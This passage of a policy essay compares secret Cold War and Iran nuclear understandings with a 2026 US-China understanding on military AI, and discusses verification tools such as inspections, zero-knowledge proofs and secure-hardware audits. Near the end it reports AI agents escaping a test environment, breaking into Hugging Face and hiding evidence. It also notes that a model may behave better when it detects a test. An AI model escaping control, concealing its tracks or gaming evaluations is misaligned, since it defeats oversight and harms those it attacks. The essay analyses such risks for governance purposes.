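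The Soviet ambassador therefore knew more about American policy than Secretary of State Rogers. *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador* (Burr, 2007) presents the records in which Kissinger and the ambassador kept Rogers uninformed. Having two channels also let Soviet negotiators seek in one what they had been refused in the other. On several occasions Nixon and Kissinger believed they had done so, for example by formally proposing in Vienna something Kissinger had already turned down in private.

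Working without experts was risky too. Kissinger explained in his memoirs that he relied on studies the bureaucracy had already written (CVCE, a European history archive, reproduces the passage in French). The studies showed him which options had broad support in the government, so he could bargain with Dobrynin on fairly safe ground without telling anyone. This would have worked only for questions the studies had covered.

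In the last argument, Kissinger wanted a letter from the Soviet premier to say that the two sides would conclude the defensive and offensive agreements "simultaneously". Dobrynin said the meaning was already clear and that asking the leadership again would take another two weeks. Kissinger settled for spoken assurances and his own memoranda of what they meant.

Nixon announced the breakthrough on television on 20 May. He had told Rogers the day before, saying that things had moved quickly while Rogers was abroad. In February, Nixon had arranged a conversation in which he vaguely mentioned "writing a letter or something", so that he could later claim to have consulted Rogers. Kissinger told Nixon that Smith had taken the news very well. *Memorandum of Conversation* records a cooler reaction, in which Smith distinguished the product from the process and expected the NATO allies to dislike the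 process.

Within days, the Soviet delegation in Vienna said it would discuss offensive weapons only after the treaty on defenses was fully negotiated, which Kissinger thought contradicted what Dobrynin had told him. The missing word had not prevented a dispute, but Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev still signed both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles on 26 May 1972.

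Editors at the State Department consider the back channel key to progress on the hardest questions between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kissinger, who ran it on the American side, agrees in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, and also credits it with an agreement on Berlin and Nixon's visit to Moscow. But Semenov's boat trip leaves some doubt about whether SALT needed it. He may have been repeating Kissinger's own idea, in which case his offer came out of the back channel. If Moscow was ready to make the same offer to Smith anyway, the front channel might have produced the agreement a little later, with the experts present.

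### The submarine loophole

The experts' absence mattered most for submarines. Kissinger's January proposal covered land-based missiles and left submarine-based missiles for later. When the American government decided it wanted submarines included, the two sides had to settle the details in the last weeks before the Moscow summit.

The two sides could not agree on how many modern submarines the Soviets had. Moscow claimed 48, counting boats under construction, and the Americans did not believe it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records an American suggestion to leave the number out of the agreement. "If you like to say you have 48, that's your privilege," the American negotiator said. The essential requirement was that the Soviets retire older missiles for the next new submarine. The published protocol allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines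 and the United States up to 710 on 44.

In June 1972, after the signing but before Nixon sent the agreements to Congress, an interagency committee under Kissinger was still discussing the Soviet Union's old diesel-powered submarines, which carried about 70 missiles in all. The State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* include a plan to tell the Soviets how the United States interpreted the rules for these boats. That summer, Kissinger and Dobrynin signed a clarification and kept it secret. Nixon had also privately assured Brezhnev that the United States had no plans to use its right to exceed its existing 656 submarine missiles.

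The papers became a scandal in June 1974, just before Nixon left for another summit in Moscow. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favored a strong defense, accused Kissinger of making secret deals. Kissinger denied it on 24 June (Michigan State University Libraries, *Excerpts of press conference*, 1974). Later that day, he acknowledged a loophole in a closed Senate hearing, according to a wire report in The Argus. The Soviets might have used what he called a "super-clever interpretation of a clause" to put modern missiles on old diesel submarines without counting them. Kissinger said that nobody had intended this and that developing a new missile for an obsolete boat would be absurd.

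Jackson reportedly accepted that the mistake was innocent. "The issue here is not 70 missiles more or less," he said. He objected that the administration had withheld a secret agreement from Congress and the public. He read out a document signed by Kissinger, which said it had to stay secret because Moscow had not agreed to release it.

By then the administration had spent some time trying to close the loophole. Soviet negotiators had refused, arguing that they could not change what much more senior people had agreed. They gave way about a week before the hearing, possibly at a late-night meeting of the joint US-Soviet compliance commission on 18 June, mentioned in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission*. One of the wire report's Senate sources was already wondering what the Americans had given up in return.

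*Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, blames Kissinger for dismissing concerns that Smith, Nitze and the government's legal and technical experts had all raised and that turned out to be legitimate. Nitze, who represented the Pentagon on the delegation, resigned from it in 1974 and became one of the most effective opponents of the next treaty.

Jackson objected to the published text of SALT I, which let the Soviets keep more missile launchers than the United States, so his opposition is not evidence that secrecy turned Congress against arms control. In 1972 he held hearings on how the administration had negotiated the accords, and persuaded Congress to demand equal numbers in any future treaty. The agreement also did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. Kienenger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, calls it a milestone that nevertheless spurred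 the arms race.

In memoirs excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger explained the attacks of 1974 by describing SALT as a "whipping boy" in a wider struggle over relations with Moscow and Nixon's fitness to govern. This explanation was convenient for Kissinger, but Nixon was then less than two months from resigning over Watergate, and his opponents had other grounds for attacking him.

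The secret papers probably made a bad situation worse, because critics of the content could now complain about dishonesty too. To keep Jackson's support for the next round, Nixon let him choose the military's representative on the delegation, according to the Defense Department's *SALT II*. Jackson chose General Edward Rowny, who later resigned to campaign against the treaty the delegation produced.

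The main agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, outlasted all of this. The Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2, and the five presidents after Nixon kept to it before George W. Bush withdrew in 2002. The back channel had supplied the treaty's outline, but Smith's delegation had worked out the text, and senators had read it before they voted.

### Oman and the Iran nuclear deal

Iran and the United States had no diplomatic relations when their officials first met secretly in Oman in July 2012. The official talks on Iran's nuclear program, which also involved Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia, were making no progress. In March 2013 William Burns, the second most senior official at the State Department, led a larger American team to Oman. The meetings became more frequent after Iranians elected a more moderate president that June.

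Secrecy let each side test the other's position. The Americans wanted to find out whether the Iranians had authority to accept real limits. The Iranians wanted to hear that they might keep a small program to enrich uranium, which can be used in reactors or, if enriched further, in bombs. Washington had long refused this, and offering it openly in 2012 would have caused an uproar in Congress and Israel.

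The United States hid the talks from its negotiating partners and Israel until about September 2013. When the official talks resumed in Geneva that November, the French foreign minister objected to the draft, partly because he thought it was too lenient on a reactor that could produce plutonium. The governments agreed on a tighter interim deal two weeks later. The same day, reporters revealed the Oman channel, which had stayed hidden for about 16 months.

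U.S. officials had lied to protect the secret talks with Iran. In February 2013 a reporter asked the State Department's spokeswoman whether the government was holding direct talks, and she said no. That December a different spokeswoman came close to admitting that the denial was untrue, and said diplomacy sometimes needs privacy. In 2016 the department acknowledged that someone had asked for several minutes of the December briefing to be cut from its online video. The deleted exchange got far more attention than the original answer had.

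The final agreement of July 2015 was public and, with its annexes, ran to more than 150 pages. But Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, also made two confidential arrangements about Iran's past work, one concerning the Parchin military site. Two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo, learned of these from agency officials in Vienna and announced within a week that they had found "secret side deals".

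The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its inspection arrangements with every country confidential, and American officials said that they had seen or been briefed on those with Iran and were satisfied. But in May 2015 Congress had passed a law, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate, that gave it time to review any deal and required the president to hand over the text and all related documents. The president did not have the inspection documents to hand over, and the House of Representatives resolved that he had broken the law. When journalists reported that Iranians would collect the samples at Parchin themselves, the agency could defend its procedures only in general terms, because it had promised Iran not to publish them.

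The Iran nuclear deal survived congressional review because its opponents won only 58 of the 60 Senate votes they needed to force a final vote. No Republican in either chamber supported the deal. President Trump withdrew the United States from it on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance.

### What killed the Iran deal

Secrecy contributed to this outcome. It kept members of Congress out while negotiators settled the most controversial concession, so no Republican had helped shape the agreement or had a reputation at stake in it. The dispute over the inspection papers also gave hesitant members a respectable reason to vote no.

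Partisanship and the content of the Iran deal look like stronger causes of the US withdrawal than the secrecy of the Oman channel. In March 2015, four months before the final text was published, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could cancel such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". In 2018, Trump objected to the deal's terms, complaining that some limits expired after 10 or 15 years and that it did not restrain Iran's missiles or its armed allies.

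Trump's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, announced in June 2017, gives a rough check on whether secrecy explains his withdrawal from the Iran deal. Nearly 200 countries had negotiated the Paris agreement with journalists and campaigners in attendance, and its text had no confidential inspection papers attached. As with the Iran deal, a Democratic president had joined without a Senate vote, and Republicans disliked what the agreement said.

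Secretary of State John Kerry explained the lack of a Senate vote on the Iran nuclear deal by telling Congress in 2015 that getting a treaty through the Senate had become "physically impossible". He was exaggerating, since the Senate had approved a nuclear arms treaty with Russia five years earlier, but a treaty with Iran would have had no chance of winning 67 votes. Partisanship therefore pushed the administration towards a weaker kind of agreement, and then gave its successor a reason to leave.

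### Published treaties that the Senate did not approve

If openness protected agreements, treaties with published texts should do better. Two of the best-known treaties on nuclear weapons did not.

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Their negotiators had worked in private, but Carter's administration told Congress much more than Nixon's had. In November 1977, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the arms control director, Paul Warnke, briefed senators in secret sessions. Six months later, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee released the transcripts with the sensitive parts removed (*Briefings by Cyrus R. Vance, Secretary of State*, 1978). Brezhnev also promised, outside the treaty, not to increase production of the Backfire bomber. His statement was public, so senators could read it and complain that it belonged in the treaty.

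They had many other complaints. Nitze argued that a modest treaty would weaken support for new American weapons and lead to worse bargains later. *The Nitze Scenario*, another chapter of his biography, describes how he thought the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 proved his point. In January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty, and it never voted.

Although the treaty was never ratified, both governments largely observed its limits until 1986, after it had been due to expire. President Reagan, who had called it "fatally flawed", kept to it for most of that time because the limits suited both sides reasonably well.

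The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Diplomats completed the text in 1996, and President Clinton was the first leader to sign it. Senate Republicans delayed it for two years and then scheduled a vote at short notice. In October 1999 it received 48 of the 67 votes it needed. Senators doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. They could weigh both concerns in public, and many had decided along party lines. The United States continued the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992.

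Both treaties failed after their texts were published, which shows that a president can disclose everything that matters and still lose. Neither is a good test of fully public negotiation, which governments hardly ever attempt with nuclear weapons.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the negotiators hid | From whom | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter promise, 1962 | A concession | Most of the government, allies, Congress, the public | Up to 27 years | The missiles left within six months, and the public learned a false lesson |
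| SALT I back channel, 1971 | The channel itself | Two cabinet secretaries, the official delegation, Congress, the public | About four months from the first offer | Two agreements in 1972, one of which lasted 30 years |
| SALT I submarine papers, 1972 | A clarification and an assurance | Congress, the public | About two years | Attacks in Congress and a hurried repair |
| Oman channel, 2012–13 | The talks themselves | Allies, Congress, the public | About 16 months | An interim deal, then the 2015 agreement, which the US left in 2018 |
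| Iran inspection papers, 2015 | Texts, though not their existence for long | Congress, the public | A week for their existence | A dispute that opponents used but did not need |
| SALT II, 1979 | Nothing known to be important | Not applicable | Not applicable | No Senate vote, but both sides largely observed it until 1986 |
| Test ban treaty, 1996 | Nothing known to be important | Not applicable | Not applicable | The Senate rejected it, but the US moratorium continued |

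Secret talks seem to have done less lasting harm than secret promises. Rogers was upset in May 1971, but Kissinger's use of a back channel did not lead senators to vote against the resulting treaty. The submarine papers did more damage because Congress had approved an agreement without knowing everything that went with it. The Jupiter promise is an exception because it stayed secret until nobody could undo the deal, which Kennedy and his advisers could hardly have counted on.

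The seven cases in the table are too few to establish a rule, however. People choose these cases because they are famous, and a secret understanding can't be famous until it becomes known. Suppose leaders reach 40 secret understandings and half of them hold. If each success has a 10 percent chance of becoming known and each failure has a 60 percent chance, the public will hear, on average, of 2 successes and 12 failures. It will conclude that secret understandings hold one time in seven instead of half the time. The bias could also run the other way, because negotiators write memoirs about their successes.

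Leaders also tend to choose secrecy for disputes that are already hard. Because the dispute with Iran was hard, an agreement would have been fragile however the two countries had reached it. A fairer comparison would need many agreements of similar difficulty, some reached in secret and some in the open, but nobody can confidently compile a list of the secret ones.

### An AI understanding after a change of government

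The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is currently closer to the leaders' exchanges of 1962 than to a treaty. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Reuters' report of Bessent's interview, carried by AsiaOne, mentions "other safeguards" besides human involvement. If these exist, the public does not know what they are, and it is unclear how many American officials do.

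The Jupiter promise lasted because the Air Force could carry it out once, without knowing the reason. A rule about human involvement applies indefinitely, and people have to know about it to follow it. A programmer who writes targeting software can't build in a step for human approval unless someone has told her that it is required and at what point. Even if the two presidents remember what they agreed, the understanding has little effect until their armed forces have a written text to apply.

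Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi faces no term limit, so Beijing is more likely than Washington to have the same leader after that date. A Chinese diplomat might then ask the next administration whether the understanding still held, as a Soviet diplomat asked Kissinger in 1970 about an earlier one. The new president's staff would look for a document. If they found only a television interview and notes from a one-hour meeting, the president could confirm the understanding, reinterpret it or deny that it had existed, depending on what was convenient at the time.

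That president might well confirm it, since it largely matches existing American policy. As with SALT II, both governments could keep observing the rule without a formal agreement, at least until one of them believed that weapons operating without human approval were winning a war.

Trump could make the understanding harder to discard by putting it in writing in Miami and showing the text to senior members of both parties in Congress. This would expose it to criticism that a private understanding avoids. A hostile successor might still abandon it, as happened with the Iran deal, whose text ran to more than 150 pages. But the successor would have to say so if the rule were written, and Chinese commanders would know that it no longer applied.

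Any side understanding would need the same treatment. There is no public evidence of one from Shenzhen, but if a secret concession on chips or Taiwan came to light two years later, a senator could use the secrecy to attack the rule on military AI without showing that the rule was a bad one. Jackson objected to the secrecy over the 70 missiles even though he did not think the missiles mattered much.

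## Can confidential commitments be verified?

With a written rule on military AI, American and Chinese commanders would know what their presidents had agreed, but neither government would know whether the other's commanders were following it. Verification means checking that a party does what it promised without relying on its word. This can be done confidentially, as when an American inspector counts the warheads on a Russian missile and reports only to Washington. That may satisfy both governments, but citizens and third countries still have to trust what one of those governments tells them.

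Defenders of confidential talks are usually satisfied if Washington and Beijing can check on each other. Critics tend to want someone outside the deal to be able to check too, since two governments that have agreed to hide something are unlikely to expose each other.

### How much inspectors need to see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that verification is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see also helps a rival plan an attack. If catching cheating takes more access than the inspected country can safely give, both countries keep arming even though they would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

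Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing UN inspectors for years. Iraq had some reason to fear the inspectors. In January 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft bombed the country, US newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

The choice of inspector can decide whether an agreement is possible. Suppose a country has ten data centers and could hide a forbidden project in any one of them. Its rival wants at least a 60 percent chance of catching the project, so the rival's inspectors need to search at least six centers, chosen at random. The country believes that showing a rival more than four would put its security at risk, so no number of inspections by the rival would satisfy both sides.

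Now suppose an international inspector conducts the searches and tells the rival only whether it found a violation. The country might then tolerate seven searches, and the two sides could agree on six or seven. If the inspector published everything it saw, the country might tolerate only two.

| Inspection arrangement | Searches needed | Searches tolerated | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
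| The rival's own officials | 6 | 4 | No |
| A confidential international inspector | 6 | 7 | Yes, on 6 or 7 |
| Inspectors who publish everything | 6 | 2 | No |
| The rival's own officials, with a rule that can be broken only by using two data centers | 4 | 4 | Yes, on 4 |

In the last row, the inspector is the same, but the rule bans only activity so large that it needs two data centers. Four random searches have about a 67 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. Governments that cannot agree on more access can therefore try limiting only what is hard to hide.

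A confidential inspector helps only if the inspected country trusts the inspector to keep its information secret, and Iraq had reason to doubt this. Even with that trust, the public cannot see the evidence behind the inspector's conclusion.

### The commission that met in private

The arms agreements of 1972 relied on spy satellites for verification, and each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's. The two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss anything suspicious that the satellites detected, and it met in Geneva at least twice a year. Under its rules, the proceedings were private, and neither side could publish them without the other's consent.

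Privacy allowed the commission to settle some questions without either side admitting a violation. In 1973 the Americans asked about new Soviet silos that might have held extra missiles. The Soviets replied that the silos were launch-control centers, and later intelligence supported this explanation. In 1975 the Americans asked why the Soviets seemed to be testing an air-defense radar against ballistic missiles, which the treaty on missile defenses prohibited, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets complained that satellites could not see through the shelters the US Air Force had put over its missile silos during construction, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

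The public knew little about any of this, so critics could easily claim that officials were covering up Soviet cheating. In December 1975 Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral who had led the US Navy, accused Henry Kissinger of concealing gross violations. Two years later Melvin Laird, who had been secretary of defense when Nixon signed the agreements, published an article in *Reader's Digest* called "Arms Control: The Russians Are Cheating!"

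The Carter administration answered in February 1978 with an unclassified report to the Senate. It listed the questions each side had raised and stated that, in every case the United States had raised, the activity had stopped or further information had removed the concern. One Soviet complaint was that the Americans were not keeping the commission's proceedings private. The report gave senators far more information than they'd had before, but it came from an administration that wanted them to approve the next treaty, and it did not convince the critics.

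The commission was less successful when Moscow was not ready to end a violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviets said this one was for tracking objects in space. President Reagan made the accusation public in January 1984, and in 1987 Moscow let three members of Congress visit the site with experts and a journalist. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

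Private complaints had not been enough, but publicity also worked slowly and needed a change of Soviet leadership. The case also depended on the size of the radar, because a satellite could photograph it and visitors could see which way it faced. A change in a drone's software would not show up in satellite photographs.

### Nuclear inspectors and intelligence

The International Atomic Energy Agency is probably the closest existing model for the confidential inspector in the example. Its standard agreement requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Countries can reject individual inspectors. Under an additional agreement offered since 1997, they can also cover sensitive equipment or restrict access to part of a site, as long as inspectors can still do their job.

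The agency publishes general conclusions every year but not the details. If inspectors find that a country has broken its obligations, the agency's 35-country board reports the matter to the UN Security Council. Third countries can therefore learn of a violation without seeing the inspectors' notes. This is more information than the Standing Consultative Commission gave them.

Confidentiality also affects what inspectors hear from other governments. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson point out that a government often knows about another country's violation but says nothing, because revealing the evidence would also reveal how its spies obtained it. Governments can share such evidence more easily with an international body that can protect it. At a closed meeting in February 1993, for example, the IAEA's board saw American satellite images of suspected nuclear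 waste sites in North Korea.

Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence after the IAEA improved its ability to protect it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They also acknowledge that countries with good intelligence services gain influence over the inspectors, because those countries choose what to pass on and others cannot easily check it.

AI has no trusted international inspector. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The best evidence may be in company logs and intelligence files that Washington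 doesn't want to publish. An inspector could examine it and report a conclusion, but Washington is unlikely to create one soon. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Full data for the rival, totals for the public

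New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, combined private verification with limited publication. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The two governments exchanged detailed lists of their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year. They also notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, and had sent more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

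Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened its front section. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built. The covers are a good answer to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because they let inspectors check compliance while hiding details that would matter in a war.

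The public saw only a few totals. In September 2022, for example, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420. Citizens could not count the warheads, but the totals were fairly good evidence. Each government had the other's full list, had inspected samples from it, and could have contradicted a false total, so deceiving the public would have required the two rivals to cooperate.

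This protection depends on the rivals wanting to expose each other. It would not help the public when both prefer to keep something secret, such as a software flaw that each is exploiting in other countries.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing to let inspectors return. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States then stopped sending its own data to Russia. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its verification system had worked for nine years, but even good verification can't make a government want to keep its promises.

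### Seismometers beside the test sites

In 1986 scientists tried a much more open form of verification. In May, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main nuclear test site. By July, American scientists were recording tremors near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Governments had been arguing about putting such stations on Soviet soil since before Khrushchev's 1962 letter about "black boxes".

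The scientists worked under their own names, spoke to journalists and published their findings, so seismologists anywhere could examine their methods. They found that the region's rock carried seismic waves well, which would make small explosions easier to detect. In 1987 they set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to see how well the instruments registered them.

The scientists showed that a test ban could be monitored, but they did not monitor an actual limit on testing. The Soviet Union was not testing nuclear weapons when the instruments arrived, and when it resumed in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch the instruments off during its tests. The project also showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments on its territory, which many Americans had doubted.

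Countries could be relatively open about seismic monitoring of nuclear tests because seismometers show roughly how big an explosion was but very little about the bomb's design. Researchers who want to verify AI agreements are looking for measurements with the same property.

### What inspectors could measure in AI

Anyone can already buy satellite images that show large data centers, their cooling equipment and their power lines. The images give a rough idea of how much computing a site can do, but they do not show whether its chips are training software for a weapon or helping students with homework.

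Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest for technologies whose military and civilian versions look alike and are widely used in both armed forces and the economy. AI fits this description fairly well. Inspectors need a great deal of access to tell the two versions apart, and that access exposes many other secrets.

Computation is probably the easiest thing to limit, because training a leading model takes so much of it. Suppose an agreement covers any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on advanced AI. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then 100,000 chips reach the threshold in:

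10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A country that had hidden 5,000 chips would need about 19 months. Inspectors could therefore miss a small stock of chips and still be fairly confident that nobody had broken the rule quickly. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold would allow increasingly dangerous models each year. It would also not cover running many copies of an existing model.

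Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors might check what declared chips had been doing:

1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them.
2. Inspectors later collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
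3. The developer gives a record of the training runs that produced them.
4. Inspectors rerun small parts of the training at a facility both sides trust, and check that the fingerprints match.

If a chip has fingerprints that match no declared training run, the developer would have to explain them. The method only covers chips that inspectors know about, so they would also need to track chips from the factory.

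Two long surveys from July 2025 reach cautiously hopeful conclusions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent approaches, which are meant to force a cheat to defeat several at once. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. The RAND survey warns that some of the technology has yet to be built or seriously attacked by testers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at Oxford, concludes that many kinds of agreement could be verified without speculative advances in technology.

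### Proving something without showing it

Arms-control researchers have also looked for ways to confirm a fact without revealing anything else. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed such a test for nuclear warheads. Inspectors would fire neutrons at a warhead and count those that passed through. The host country would load the detectors in advance with the reverse of the pattern that a genuine warhead makes. A genuine warhead would then produce an even reading, from which inspectors could learn nothing about its design, while a fake would leave a visible pattern.

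A "zero-knowledge proof" does something similar with mathematics. A company could publish a fingerprint of the model that passed a safety test, then prove that a particular answer came from that model without revealing the weights. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues produced such a proof in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. The leading models are far larger and answer huge numbers of questions, so proving every answer would be impractical. Inspectors might instead ask for proofs of a random sample of answers.

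Secure hardware is faster. Some processors have a sealed area meant to stop even the machine's owner from seeing or altering what happens inside. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues used such an area to run safety tests on one of Meta's Llama models. The hardware produced a signed certificate of the result without the auditor having to see the model or the developer having to see the test questions.

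The certificate can be trusted only if the hardware is secure. In October 2025 a team of American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract secret keys. A server's owner could use those keys to forge certificates. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which slightly reduces the risk for someone renting a server but doesn't help an inspector, because the party suspected of cheating owns the building.

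Even a perfect certificate would prove only that a test took place and what the score was. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, or if the test misses the dangerous ability, everyone could verify the score without learning whether the model is safe.

Still, these methods could weaken the link between verification and secrecy. Under New START, an inspector had to be in the room to count the covered warheads, and everyone else had to rely on the inspector's government for the result. Anyone with a copy can check many mathematical proofs. If American and Chinese companies published such proofs about their models, a hospital in Brazil could confirm that a model had passed an agreed test without seeing the model or trusting either government. The hospital would still have to trust someone else to tell it whether undeclared models were running on undeclared chips.

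The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be much harder to verify. A drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Armed forces would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the video and the operator's command, and give an international body only a digital fingerprint of it. If another country later questioned the attack, the armed forces could open the record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed it since. The fingerprint would not prove that the original record was genuine or that the operator had time to think.

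AsiaOne's report on Scott Bessent's interview does not say whether the understanding's "other safeguards" include verification. Without verification, each president is relying on the other's interest in keeping humans in charge.

### What the incident channel covers

The incident channel agreement that the two governments made in September 2026 is easier to keep than a limit on weapons, since it requires them only to warn each other. But this promise also needs some checking, because a government can fail to send a warning, send it too late or send a false one.

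American officials have described the channel in at least two ways. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). In November, according to EconoTimes, he spoke of a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models.

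These versions would cover different events. If terrorists used a stolen American model to attack a port in Europe, the November version would seem to require the United States to tell China. Under the September version, American officials would first have to decide that the attack affected national security. Neither version is clear about models that anyone can download. If a criminal in Brazil modifies a Chinese model and attacks a bank with it, China may not consider it a Chinese incident or even know about it.

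The Chinese side has said less. Xinhua's September list of summit results refers only to "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". He was talking about the wider dialogue, but the remark suggests that Beijing may be as interested in deliberate attacks as in accidents. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November does not mention the channel.

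Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American negotiators kept the contentious subject of chip export controls out of the September talks. She also cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the Americans planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information on threats. It is unclear whether they did. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the proposal. Companies will often know about an incident well before their governments.

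### Thresholds, staff and follow-up

Older agreements show how governments can set a threshold for reporting incidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to report a nuclear accident if radiation could affect another country's safety. Both texts leave room for judgment, but they are clear enough for an official on duty to apply.

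Chernobyl also shows why an AI incident would be easier to hide than a nuclear accident. Moscow said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. An AI system that escapes from its test environment leaves no fallout, and if it stays on the company's own computers, nobody outside the company may ever have evidence of the incident.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, thinks a notification mechanism could help even if the countries have little trust in each other, because it only requires both to recognize that they are vulnerable. He told Lim and Kok that it would need named contacts,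 a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures.

As of 17 November 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Both questions have troubled earlier US-China arrangements. A phone line does not help if the person at the other end needs permission to answer. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

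Changes of government are another danger. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the official AI channel begun in Geneva in 2024 did not survive the change of US administration, and attributes this mainly to how it was staffed. The 2026 talks have depended heavily on Bessent, who may not be in office after January 2029.

The US State Department already has an office that could run an AI channel. Its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center opened in 1988, operates around the clock and handled the New START notifications. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use it for serious cyber incidents too. In 2016 the Obama administration used that link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. A line set up to prevent misunderstandings can therefore also carry accusations, and the staff of an AI channel should expect to handle some.

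They should also expect others to doubt what they say. Bessent told CNBC in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. An official who already believes this may not accept a Chinese assurance that the latest attack was an accident.

### Following one incident through the channel

OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before the channel existed. Lim and Kok describe an autonomous swarm of 700 agents. Their newspaper had earlier reported that, according to investigations, the agents tried to hide evidence of what they had done. In the following hypothetical account, Washington and Beijing were already running an incident channel.

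OpenAI's staff would have had to notice that the agents had left the test environment. Only the company's logs could show when this happened, and those logs are less reliable if agents hide their tracks. Hugging Face would have had separate evidence of the break-in from its own systems. That evidence is a useful check because Hugging Face has no reason to protect OpenAI and can publish what it knows, as its chief executive did at the UN in September.

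The US government would then have had to learn of the incident, either from one of the companies or from its own agencies, and decide whether to report it. Under Bessent's September description, it could have decided not to, because an American company's agents had attacked another American company and officials might not have considered this a matter of Chinese national security. Under his November description, a serious incident involving an American model would have been enough to call for a report.

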